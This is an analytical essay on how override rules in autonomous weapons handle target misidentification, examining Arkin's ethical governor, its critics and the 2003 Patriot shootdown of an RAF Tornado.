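# Rule-Based Override Layers in Autonomous Weapons and the Misidentification of Targets

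## How a weapon identifies a target and where override rules act

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects targets and uses force on them without further human action. Many of these weapons have an override layer, a set of fixed rules that can block an attack after the weapon has chosen a target but before it fires. One rule might forbid firing outside a given area, and another might forbid firing at any aircraft that answers a friendly radio challenge. Designers add such rules partly to guard against misidentification, which means treating a person or object as a lawful, hostile target when it is not one.

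The definition follows US military policy, Directive 3000.09. No definition has international agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, points out that the US definition depends on the human operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication, so some old and fairly simple machines qualify. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the Phalanx as the best-known case. This radar-guided gun has defended warships since 1980, and it searches, tracks, fires and checks for a kill with no operator input during the engagement. A weapon with a human supervisor can also qualify. Patriot and Aegis air defence systems running in automatic mode will fire unless an operator stops them.

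Experts disagree about whether landmines are autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts them as unsophisticated ones in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sari excludes them because a mine only reacts to whatever sets it off and never chooses among candidates. The dispute matters for treaty drafting, but the mine is a useful example of how targeting works either way, because its logic is about as simple as targeting logic gets.

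A missile fired at a particular ship that an officer has picked is not autonomous in this sense, even if it steers itself. Software that recommends targets to people is not autonomous either. Even when a weapon is autonomous, people make part of the choice. They choose a category of target, such as hostile air defence radars, and describe it to the machine, which then finds the individual targets.

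### From detection to firing

Officers call the steps that end in an attack the "detect-to-engage sequence" or "kill chain". For example, an aircraft might be flying towards a warship whose air defences are in automatic mode.

The ship's radar sends out pulses and receives echoes, many of them from waves, rain and birds. Detection software compares each echo with the background and passes on the ones that stand out. Each detection is little more than a dot with a bearing, a range and a time, and it doesn't show what made the echo.

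The tracker receives dots from successive radar sweeps and works out which ones came from the same object. It joins those dots into a track, which it uses to compute speed, heading and, if the radar measures elevation, altitude. Even at this stage, the tracker can make errors. When two aircraft cross close together, it can swap them and assign each one the other's history.

The classifier assigns the object to a class. It receives the track and any other data the ship has on the object, such as its radio emissions or its response to IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code). It compares these data with the weapon's target profiles. Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, set out the idea of a target profile in a 2019 discussion paper as the pattern of sensor data that represents a target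 and leads to force when matched. The classifier outputs a label, such as "anti-ship missile", and often a confidence score, which is a numerical estimate of how likely the label is to be correct.

The system then checks its rules. In Article 36's model, a match leads to force only "if other system conditions allow it", and the override layer is one of those conditions. The layer receives the label and any other inputs its designers gave it, such as the ship's position, a map, the time and the setting of an operator's switch. It then either permits or blocks the use of force. In a design like this one, it does not receive the raw echoes.

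The firing step receives the permission and the track, computes an aim point and launches. Some weapons can still abort after launch. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, circles over an assigned area, compares any radar signal it picks up with a stored library of hostile systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the drone breaks off the attack. This abort uses sensor data that was not available to the rule check before launch. But it is triggered by the loss of the signal, not by finding that the signal came from the wrong radar.

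In a strike under NATO doctrine, the last check before firing is positive identification, in which the crew must establish, by eye or by instruments, that the object is the target headquarters approved. An autonomous weapon has no crew to make this check. Sari argues that matching an object against the target profile serves as positive identification instead, and that nobody can do this before activation because there is no particular object to identify until the weapon has found one.

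### Written criteria and trained models

A classifier can work in two ways. In one, engineers write the criteria in advance. A hypothetical rule might label an object a missile if it is faster than 600 metres per second, below a certain altitude, heading for the ship and not responding to IFF. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, says Aegis and Patriot work this way, using IF-THEN code whose behaviour engineers can, in principle, specify completely and trace afterwards.

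"Specified completely" means that someone can work out, before the weapon is switched on, which label every possible combination of readings will produce, though the label may still be wrong. Article 36 describes a target profile as "always only an approximation of intent". Its example is an anti-personnel mine that explodes under any weight above 10 kilograms. That profile is simple to state, but it covers soldiers, children, animals and vehicles alike. An anti-vehicle mine set at 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, because fewer things weigh that much, but its sensor still cannot tell an army truck from a farmer's.

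With a trained model nobody writes the conditions. Engineers show the model many labelled examples, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with theirs. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, has a mode of this type. According to Rafael it learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike and compares them with what its camera picks up on the approach. (In normal use a pilot assigns each bomb its own target, so this is not an autonomous weapon. Sari uses it as the model for one that would search an area by itself.)

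In Sari's comparison of the Harpy with the SPICE-250, the Harpy matches a hostile radar's emission, which is what defines its target category. A camera-based model matches proxies, visual features that happened to accompany artillery pieces in its training images, so its reliability depends on how well those features track the real category. Article 36 adds that the objects that fool such a model may not resemble the target in any way a person would notice. A commander can look at the mine's profile and list the innocent things that would set it off, but nobody can confidently write such a list for a trained model.

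Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes the difference as one between deterministic and non-deterministic software, which seems slightly inaccurate. A trained model with fixed weights will normally return the same label for the same picture every time. But it contains no readable statement of where the boundary lies between "target" and "not a target", so engineers have to look for it by testing.

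Much of the appeal of an override layer on a weapon with a trained classifier is that the rules stay short and readable even when the model is not, so a lawyer or a tester can review them one at a time. The rules still rely on the label the model assigns to the target.

### Wrong type, wrong side, wrong status

A weapon can mistake one type of object for another, as when a US Patriot battery took a British Tornado jet for a missile in 2003 and shot it down. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a short version of Sari's argument, notes that establishing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van. Better sensors have the best chance of fixing errors of type, since a van and a launcher differ in ways that instruments can measure.

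A weapon can also identify a target's type correctly but mistake which side it belongs to. For example, the classifier may correctly recognise a friendly fighter jet whose transponder has failed or holds yesterday's code. The weapon then receives no valid reply and labels the jet "hostile". A weapon that homes in on radars has the same problem if both armies use the same model. A sharper image does not help much here, because the relevant difference is who owns the equipment. That information has to come from another source, such as a transponder or a report of where friendly forces are.

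Errors of status are even harder. The weapon detects a person where the enemy is, but he is a civilian or a soldier who has just surrendered. The ICRC lists what these weapons sense: heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. A man who has dropped his rifle and put his hands up gives off the same heat as he did a minute earlier, but his legal status has changed. The ICRC stresses that such changes can come shortly before a strike, and it also states that autonomous weapons have difficulty recognising wounded or surrendering soldiers.

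People make all of these mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter, getting both its type and its status wrong, and killed the 290 people on board. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. CNAS sees this as a reason for more automation in target identification. The analysis does show that human judgement is fallible, but it gives no error rate for machines doing the same job, and CNAS warns in the same paper that current AI is brittle when circumstances change.

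### Counting the errors

Any classifier makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a friendly or protected object labeled as a target, and a false negative is a real target that the classifier fails to label as one. This table uses made-up numbers for a weapon that encounters 1,000 objects, 50 of them hostile.

| | Really hostile | Not hostile | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled "target" | 45 | 19 | 64 |
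| Not labelled "target" | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of non-hostile objects that the classifier labels as targets, which here is 19 out of 950, or 2%. If the weapon fires at everything labeled a target, 19 of its 64 attacks, or 30%, are wrong. This share is much higher than the false-positive rate because only 5% of the objects the weapon meets are hostile, a figure called the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were hostile and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would label about 9 hostile objects and 20 non-hostile ones as targets, and more than two-thirds of the attacks would be wrong.

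Designers can reduce missed targets by accepting more false matches, and vice versa. Article 36 notes that a very narrow target profile tends to miss real targets whose readings do not match it closely enough, while a crude one matches more of the wrong things and so needs tighter control over where and when people use the weapon. At the same error rate, a weapon that can fire repeatedly has more chances to kill someone by mistake.

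An override layer can only remove objects from the top row, the 64 that the classifier labeled hostile. It cannot recover the 5 hostile objects that the classifier missed, and every real target it removes adds to that number.

### Six things a rule can read

Override rules are usually hard constraints, which no other consideration in the system may outweigh. They otherwise have little in common, and the most useful way to sort them is by the information they take as input.

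| What the rule reads | Example of a rule | Where the information comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The classifier's label | Do not fire at anything labelled "ambulance" | The classifier |
| The confidence score | Do not fire if the score is below 0.95 | The classifier |
| A position | Do not fire outside this box | Navigation and tracking |
| A stored list | Do not fire near a hospital on the no-strike list | A database that people compiled earlier, plus a position |
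| A friendly signal | Do not fire at an aircraft that gave a valid IFF reply | The object's own transponder |
| A human command | Do not fire while the operator's hold order stands | A person, usually looking at a screen |

Real weapons combine several rules. CNAS describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American prototype from after the 1991 Gulf War that would have searched a 62-square-mile box for missile launchers and attacked only objects that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought that even with both the boundary and the library, the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or search time grew.

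The distinction between classifiers and override rules is not perfectly clear. A library of approved targets is a stored list, but matching an object against it is also what a classifier does. An IFF reply may be one of several criteria the classifier uses, in which case other evidence may outweigh a valid friendly reply. It may instead act as a separate veto after classification, which no other evidence can override.

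Rules that rely on labels have drawn the most criticism. Article 36 writes their general form as "x, unless the proximity of y or z". The usual example is a weapon that holds fire when it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and that their markings are more or less visible depending on conditions, so some will not match the designers' profile. It is also concerned that a weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. Finally, it fears that commanders who trust the rule will attack in places where they would otherwise have held back. This last objection is a prediction about people and could prove wrong, but the first is hard to answer. Article 36 is less critical of a narrower case, a ship's missile defence that stops shooting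 when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because protected objects can appear in few ways at sea. For all such rules, it suggests that operators estimate civilian harm as if the rule were not there.

The question for each of the six kinds of rule is when it can stop a wrong attack. With the made-up counts, this means asking whether the rule can pick out some of the 19 without rejecting most of the 45, and what must be true of the information it uses for that to happen.

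## The ethical governor, a published design for a rule-based veto

Most of the code inside fielded weapons is secret, but the design of one override layer is public, including its pseudocode. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built it in 2009 with funding from the US Army Research Office. They called it the ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes it as a "bolt-on component" between a robot's control software and the hardware that carries out its commands.

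The control software proposes an action, ρ. If ρ is lethal and breaks a rule, the governor replaces it with the null response, ø, and the robot continues its mission without firing. The governor also sends the robot's planning software the rule that blocked the attack, and the planning software passes it on to the human commander.

### What the governor stores and what it reads

Each rule is a record with seven fields. The designers published this one, which protects cultural property, as their example.

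| Field | Entry for cultural property |
| --- | --- |
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Text of the ban on attacking buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and so on |
| Classification | Blank in the example (options include "discrimination" and "proportionality") |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

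The governor blocks an attack when both statements in the logical form are true, because the attack would then breach the prohibition. The descriptions are for people to read, and the classification affects only the order in which the software processes the rules.

The ethical governor stores rules from the laws of war in long-term memory because they rarely change, and altering them requires two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the mission's rules of engagement, which are a command's orders on when and against what its units may use force. These include prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside the mission's boundaries, and obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged."

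A module called the evidence generator supplies the information the governor uses to apply its rules. It converts sensor readings, the proposed action, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence into short true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside the kill zone (the area where the mission allows attacks) or that it is close to a medical facility. It posts these statements on a shared list called the evidence blackboard, which the part of the governor that checks prohibitions and obligations reads. The evidence generator rebuilds the list every time the control software proposes an action.

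The statement TargetDiscriminated depends on the robot's perception software, which must supply a pair (p, λ) for each object. Here p is the perceived class, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and λ is the confidence score. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. If λ falls below τ, the target is ineligible, and the robot can manoeuvre for a better look instead of shooting. If λ reaches τ, the target counts as discriminated, and a pair such as (combatant, 0.96) is reduced to "true". The rules that follow receive only that value, without λ or the image it was based on.

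The designers planned for outside intelligence to update the label before an attack. In 2009 they called the methods for this "yet to be determined but likely probabilistic".

### The order of the checks

The governor runs its loop only while the robot is authorised to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. It makes four checks inside the loop.

1. **Sufficient discrimination.** If the target has not reached the threshold, there is no attack.
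2. **Prohibitions.** Every active prohibition must come out false. If one comes out true, the robot holds fire, reports and replans. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it calls friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. **Obligations.** At least one active obligation must come out true. Otherwise there is no attack, even if an attack would break no rule.
4. **Collateral damage.** The governor looks for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to everything else.

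The third check is stricter than a plain list of bans. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) makes obligations "the sole justification" for lethal force, so the robot can't attack something merely because no rule forbids it. Before the mission, the operator must read every obligation and accept each one with a checkbox. The accompanying explanation must cover how the system determines who is a combatant. This is a sensible requirement, but the operator reads the explanation before the robot has encountered anyone.

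The collateral damage search starts with the most effective weapon on board and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards the points that would breach a prohibition, estimates casualties and structural damage (labeled "carnage" in the pseudocode) for the rest, and keeps the point with the lowest estimate. The acceptable amount depends on the target's military necessity, which the designers rate from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. If the best release point would still cause too much damage, the search moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapons remain, the governor blocks the attack.

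All the figures in the prototype are hypothetical. They give a GBU-12 bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and a 2,000-foot radius within which it can hurt noncombatants. A chain gun has a 2% chance of destroying the convoy and a one-foot radius.

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) calls this kind of search the easy proportionality problem. For example, choosing the right bomb might mean that 50 children die at a school instead of 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander can decide that, but the governor uses a five-row table to make the decision.

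### Two simulated missions

The designers tested the governor on a simulated drone with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. They set the control software to attack any enemy it identified, so only the governor could stop an attack.

In one simulation, which the designers based loosely on a real event, the drone finds a muster of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone. The control software proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts that the target is discriminated, a muster, within the kill zone and close to a cultural landmark, since the designers count the cemetery as one. This makes the cultural property rule true, so the governor suppresses the attack.

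In the second, harder simulation, an enemy convoy is in the other kill zone, with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition applies at first, and the order to engage enemy convoys provides the required obligation, so the decision depends on the collateral damage search. The search rejects one release point for the GBU-12 because it would damage the hospital, which the laws of war forbid. It also rejects points that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that. It eventually finds a point that spares both buildings but might still kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits the attack because no release point would eliminate the risk to noncombatants and the rules tolerate limited harm.

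Both simulations start with a real enemy that the drone has correctly identified. They show that the logic works as its designers intended when its inputs are correct, but neither tests misidentification.

### The same algorithm with a wrong label

The following example and its numbers are invented, but the checks are from the governor's design. Twenty villagers are carrying a coffin across an open field inside the kill zone, a mile from the cemetery. The perception software misidentifies them as soldiers and outputs (combatant, 0.97), which is above the mission threshold of 0.95. The mission also has an obligation to engage enemy musters, modeled on the published obligation for convoys.

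| Check | What the governor has to go on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient discrimination | Combatant, 0.97 against a threshold of 0.95 | Passed |
| Ban on firing outside the kill zone | Position is inside | No breach |
| Ban on attacks near cultural property | No landmark nearby | No breach |
| Ban on attacking hospitals | No hospital nearby | No breach |
| Obligation to fire | Enemy muster present | Met |
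| Collateral damage | No noncombatants detected nearby | None expected |

The governor permits the attack, and every part of it has worked as designed. The same thing happens with any rule that relies only on the label to identify the target.

The collateral damage check exists to protect civilians, but the system has classed the mourners as combatants, so it counts their deaths as destruction of the target rather than collateral damage. The search therefore starts with the weapon most likely to kill them, and because the field is otherwise empty, it finds no collateral damage that would rule that weapon out.

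The wrong label also creates the obligation. If the software had labelled the mourners correctly, no obligation would have applied and the drone would have flown on. The obligation check does filter out some errors. If the software had mistaken the coffin for an artillery piece, and the mission's orders did not mention artillery, the drone would have held fire. But a weapon's classifier mostly looks for objects on its target list, so many of its mistakes will involve labels that trigger an obligation.

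If the procession had reached the cemetery, the governor would have blocked the attack even with the mourners mislabeled as soldiers, because the cultural property rule also uses the target's location. The label would still have been wrong, so the mourners would have been in danger again once they left.

Arkin's group also designed an "ethical adaptor", which acts after an attack. The robot estimates the damage it did and compares this with its forecast. If the damage exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, the adaptor adds to a running score that the designers named "guilt". As the score rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, until none are left. The score cannot fall during the mission unless an operator overrides it.

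In the field with the coffin, the robot's sensors would presumably report that it had killed twenty combatants and no civilians, as forecast. The score would rise only if another source contradicted them. In the group's demonstration, troops on the ground discover that a strike has killed two noncombatants. The adaptor can use a report like that, but not to prevent the deaths in the first strike.

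### The assumption and its critics

In 2009, Arkin and his co-designers called accurate target discrimination in the fog of war "a major assumption of this research". Arkin and colleagues later conceded that it was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they believed that machines could eventually do it better than people.

Arkin gives six reasons for that belief in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article drawn mainly from his 2009 book. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in uncertain cases. It will have better sensors, such as radar that penetrates walls. It has no fear or anger to cloud its judgement. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to bend new information to fit what they expect, which may have contributed to the Vincennes shootdown. It can combine more information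 from more sources before it fires. And a robot that works alongside soldiers could report their violations, which might deter them.

The last reason has nothing to do with identifying targets. Better sensors and more sources of information could well reduce errors, although they help less in determining a person's legal status than in identifying a type of vehicle. Readiness to hold fire matters most for an override layer, but it only helps if the robot's confidence is low when it is wrong, and the mourners scored 0.97.

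Arkin presents all of this as unfinished. The same article lists better discrimination, "especially with regard to combatant-noncombatant status", among the "daunting problems remaining". In a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), he described research on ethical autonomy as still at a very early stage and judged that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away", which puts the early end of his range at 2027.

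Sharkey objects mainly to this assumption. He calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet developed. In his view, robots lack sensing good enough to separate civilians from combatants, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could put into code, and the common sense to read a situation. He concludes that there is no evidence that machines will ever make the distinction as well as soldiers can.

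Sharkey develops the point about definitions in *Killing Made Easy* (2012). A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the instruction is useless without a precise test for being a civilian. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves this to common sense, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Sharkey also takes up a case from *The Economist*, in which a drone waits to fire until a car full of terrorists is clear of a school bus. He asks how the drone would distinguish a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards, though he admits that Arkin never listed this among the governor's tasks. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of the person's intentions, which a robot could not have.

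Some of this criticism is out of date, and some was always overstated. Sharkey wrote in 2012 that a robot's sensors could establish that something was a human but not much else, and image recognition can now do much more. He also wrote that the governor has no inference engine, although the prototype included a working logic interpreter. Human Rights Watch's claim about what robots could never do goes further than its evidence. But the problem with definitions remains, because a programmer with a better camera still needs to know what to look for. Sharkey's main point about the governor, that it does no identifying of its own, also still holds.

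Sharkey also borrows an argument from Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, who complained that AI researchers name parts of their programs after what they hope the parts will do. McDermott proposed replacing such a name with something like "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still found the program convincing. Sharkey applies this test to the words "ethical" and "humane", but it applies equally to TargetDiscriminated. After the replacement, the governor's first check allows an attack to proceed if G0034 is true. Nothing else in the governor connects G0034 to whether the people on the ground are soldiers. The perception software has to supply that connection, and the governor does not verify it.

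Arkin and Sharkey agree about the governor more than their argument suggests. Both accept that it needs another system to identify the target, and Sharkey writes that the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints that reduce civilian deaths. They disagree about whether anyone will build a perception system good enough for those constraints to rely on, and whether it is safe to talk as if someone will.

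### Proof before the mission

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon have tried to do much of the checking before the robot sets out. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) write a mission as a chart of goals. The robot can leave a goal when it succeeds, fails permanently, or detects that continuing would break a constraint. They translate the chart into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations from which software can derive conclusions. The software can then prove that no possible run of the mission would violate a vehicle's constraints. A constraint can also require the robot to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force.

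A proof covers every path through the mission, whereas the governor checks one proposed action at a time. Commanders can therefore use a proof to find a badly written plan before the mission begins.

The proof relies on facts that people enter in the ontology. One entry, canIdentify, records that a given vehicle can recognise when it is about to violate a given constraint, and the proof assumes that this is true. If an engineer records that an underwater drone can recognise a hospital ship, but the drone in fact confuses hospital ships with freighters, the proof still succeeds. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "assumes built-in capabilities in this area", and they leave developers to specify the conditions that signal a coming violation. They can therefore prove that the mission will obey its rules if the robot has the recognition abilities recorded in the ontology.

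The assumption is reasonable for some constraints. In his UNODA chapter, Arkin describes a test of the school's earlier work in which an undersea vehicle had to search an area while staying out of forbidden regions. A vehicle can tell from its own position whether it has entered a forbidden region, without classifying anything. For a constraint that protects civilians, canIdentify is true only if the robot has the ability that Sharkey says robots lack. The design does require someone to write the assumption down, so a tester can find it and try to disprove it.

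### A lock that needs a key

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, criticized the governor for nearly the opposite reason to Sharkey. He worried that it would slow the weapon and prevent legitimate attacks, and he objected that it could not learn. His alternative keeps the weapon locked until its sensor data produce a suitable "codified key".

The key is a row of segments. One holds a time stamp and another holds the target's characteristics as the sensors recorded them. Others show whether the target is hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, and whether it is a combatant. The completed key triggers one of 14 switching rules, whose actions include launching a planned attack, inviting a human operator to fire, and tracking a surrendering target without shooting. If a key triggers more than one rule, the system treats this as a "key clash" and waits for a new key.

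The facts in the key come from the weapon's own sensors, so the mourners in the field would produce a valid key that describes them as hostile combatants. Its segments would all rest on the same mistaken reading, so there would be no conflict between them to detect. One of Musandu's rules blocks an attack when the key contains errors, but by errors he means malfunctions in the sensors, hardware or software. Another rule adds a new way to go wrong by letting the weapon learn from a target's behaviour that the target is hostile and then start an attack.

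His "mistaken-abort" rule is more promising. In his example, a missile is already flying toward what was identified as a man planting a roadside bomb, but it breaks off after reclassifying the target as a toddler playing marbles. The weapon checks the label against new evidence from closer range, which could catch errors caused by distance or a poor angle.

Musandu does not explain how the missile would work this out, and he wrote no code for it. He acknowledged that the technology of the time was not good enough for war, citing an image recogniser that was 15.8% accurate across 20,000 categories. Recognisers are far better now, but a second look with the same camera and model will not fix every kind of mistake. If the model misclassified a funeral as a patrol because its training images contained no funerals, a sharper picture may get the same label.

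## Classification and firing rules in air defence, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The ethical governor was a research prototype, but air defence crews have worked with a similar arrangement since the 1980s. Software assigns each track to a class by written criteria. Other rules, some in the software and some in the crew's orders, determine whether the weapon may fire at that class. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries working this way shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Investigators published enough about the Tornado for outsiders to trace how it was misclassified and why each safeguard failed to correct the error.

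### From track to launch

On US Navy cruisers and destroyers, the crew supply some of the criteria Aegis uses. Operators enter "doctrine statements" at a console. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes these as if-then rules about a track. A statement can use the track's position, course and speed, whether it is inbound, how close it will pass, its IFF response, any identity it already has, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Before a deployment, the crew find out which threats they are likely to meet and write statements to match. They should revise these when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

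Aegis's rules, for example, should label a contact as a US military aircraft if its speed, altitude, bearing and range fit one and it returns a military IFF code. If the readings fit an incoming missile, Aegis can then select and launch a weapon by itself.

In practice, US Navy doctrine puts a human decision before the launch. Crews write this step into the doctrine statements, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the missile launchers. The switch is about as simple as an override layer can be. It uses no track data, so a faulty track can't defeat it. But it blocks correct and mistaken launches alike, and the person with the key has to tell them apart.

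Montgomery, a Navy commander, thinks this stop could lead to the loss of ships. Her paper opens with an invented attack in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer less than five seconds after the alarm, while its crew had Aegis set to wait for permission. The Aegis operators she interviewed did not trust the system enough to run it any other way, and much of their distrust came from not understanding how the doctrine statements interact. A track's final label can depend on several statements at once, which can make written criteria less readable than they are supposed to be, even if each statement is easy to read by itself.

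The Phalanx gun uses cruder criteria. It searches for objects approaching the ship on a path that could hit it, at a speed between preset limits. It sends no IFF challenge, so a friendly aircraft on such a path could meet the criteria as a missile would. The main protections for friendly aircraft are the gun's short range and its crew, who can stop it from firing or keep it out of automatic mode while aircraft are near.

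Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, has separate settings for identifying and for firing. Identification can be automatic or manual, and engagement can be automatic or semi-automatic, so a crew can let the software identify targets and keep the launch decision. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described the operating procedure in Iraq as "largely automatic" and noted that a defence against heavy missile attacks would need such a design.

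In 2003, a Patriot battery's permission to fire depended on how its software classified a radar track. The batteries were assigned to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which fly in an arc to a target on the ground. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft, so a jet was in little danger from them unless the software labelled it as one of these two kinds of missile, which made it a target.

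One of the firing rules used a missile's predicted landing point. A US Central Command spokesperson told *Arms Control Today* that Patriot units held fire on six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land ("Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited"). The rule was based on good information, since a ballistic missile's landing point can be calculated from its measured path.

US air defence units follow standing orders in addition to the software's rules. They work under one of three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", the strictest status, they may fire only in self-defence or when a commander orders it. Commanders can also stop an attack that has already begun. After "cease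 fire", a unit launches no more missiles at the track but lets those already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order under which the crew must also try to keep missiles in the air from hitting the target.

Much of this doctrine is public. The US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), for example, carries no limit on distribution. But the Army has not published the speeds, angles and altitudes that Patriot's software used to classify a track as an anti-radiation missile in 2003, so outsiders know what kinds of things the criteria measure but not the thresholds. The Navy keeps secret how often the Aegis radar detects contacts that don't exist or misses ones that do, and the Defense Science Board released only a short summary of its Patriot report.

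### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The fullest public account of the shootdown of the second, ZG710, is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and witness statements from British and American personnel.

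The ground crew tested the Tornado's IFF before engine start and found it working, though they tested only Mode 4, the encrypted form, as was then the procedure. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault either. The navigator checked the switches at the proper times, and they were set correctly. But the RAF board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any challenge during the mission. It thought the most likely cause of the apparent IFF failure was a loss of power of a kind that the cockpit might not display.

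The Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. At 23:48 GMT, almost three in the morning in Kuwait, the Tornado had just begun its descent towards the base, which met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The battery crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply.

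According to the RAF board, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different stretches of the engagement. The crew launched in self-defence, and the missile hit ZG710 at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

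Quite a few safeguards stood between the Tornado and that missile.

| Safeguard | What it checked | Why it did not stop the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot's missile criteria | Flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply | They were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Mode 4 IFF | An encrypted reply from the aircraft | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault |
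| Mode 1 IFF | An unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Ground test and cockpit checks | Mode 4 before engine start, then the switch settings | Neither revealed the fault |
| Procedure for flying without IFF | What a crew should do after a failure | The crew did not know that their IFF had failed |
| Published return procedure | The aircraft's speed and height on the way home | ZG710 complied, but the procedure took no account of where the Patriot batteries were |
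| Wider air picture | Tracks and reports from other units | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US |
| Patriot crew | The symbol on the screen and the result of the IFF challenge | Both suggested a missile, and the crew's training was to fire early |
| Self-defence rules | Whether an anti-radiation missile was attacking | The label met the condition |

Of the items in this table, only the transponder is known to have broken. Everything else worked as its designers intended, was missing, or was an instruction that turned out not to help. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis about this shootdown, starts from the idea that a reliable system can be unsafe, because parts that each do their job can still combine to cause an accident. Patriot's software, for example, correctly applied criteria that were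 wrong for that airspace.

The IFF check was much better at clearing a friend than at confirming an enemy. The RAF board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have kept the system from classifying the aircraft as a missile and the crew from firing on it. Missiles don't carry transponders, so the software counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a missile. When the crew then challenged the track themselves and got no reply, they gained no new evidence that it was a missile, because a broken transponder would have failed to answer both times.

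The RAF board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. It is unclear how much the codes would have helped, because if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF installation, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

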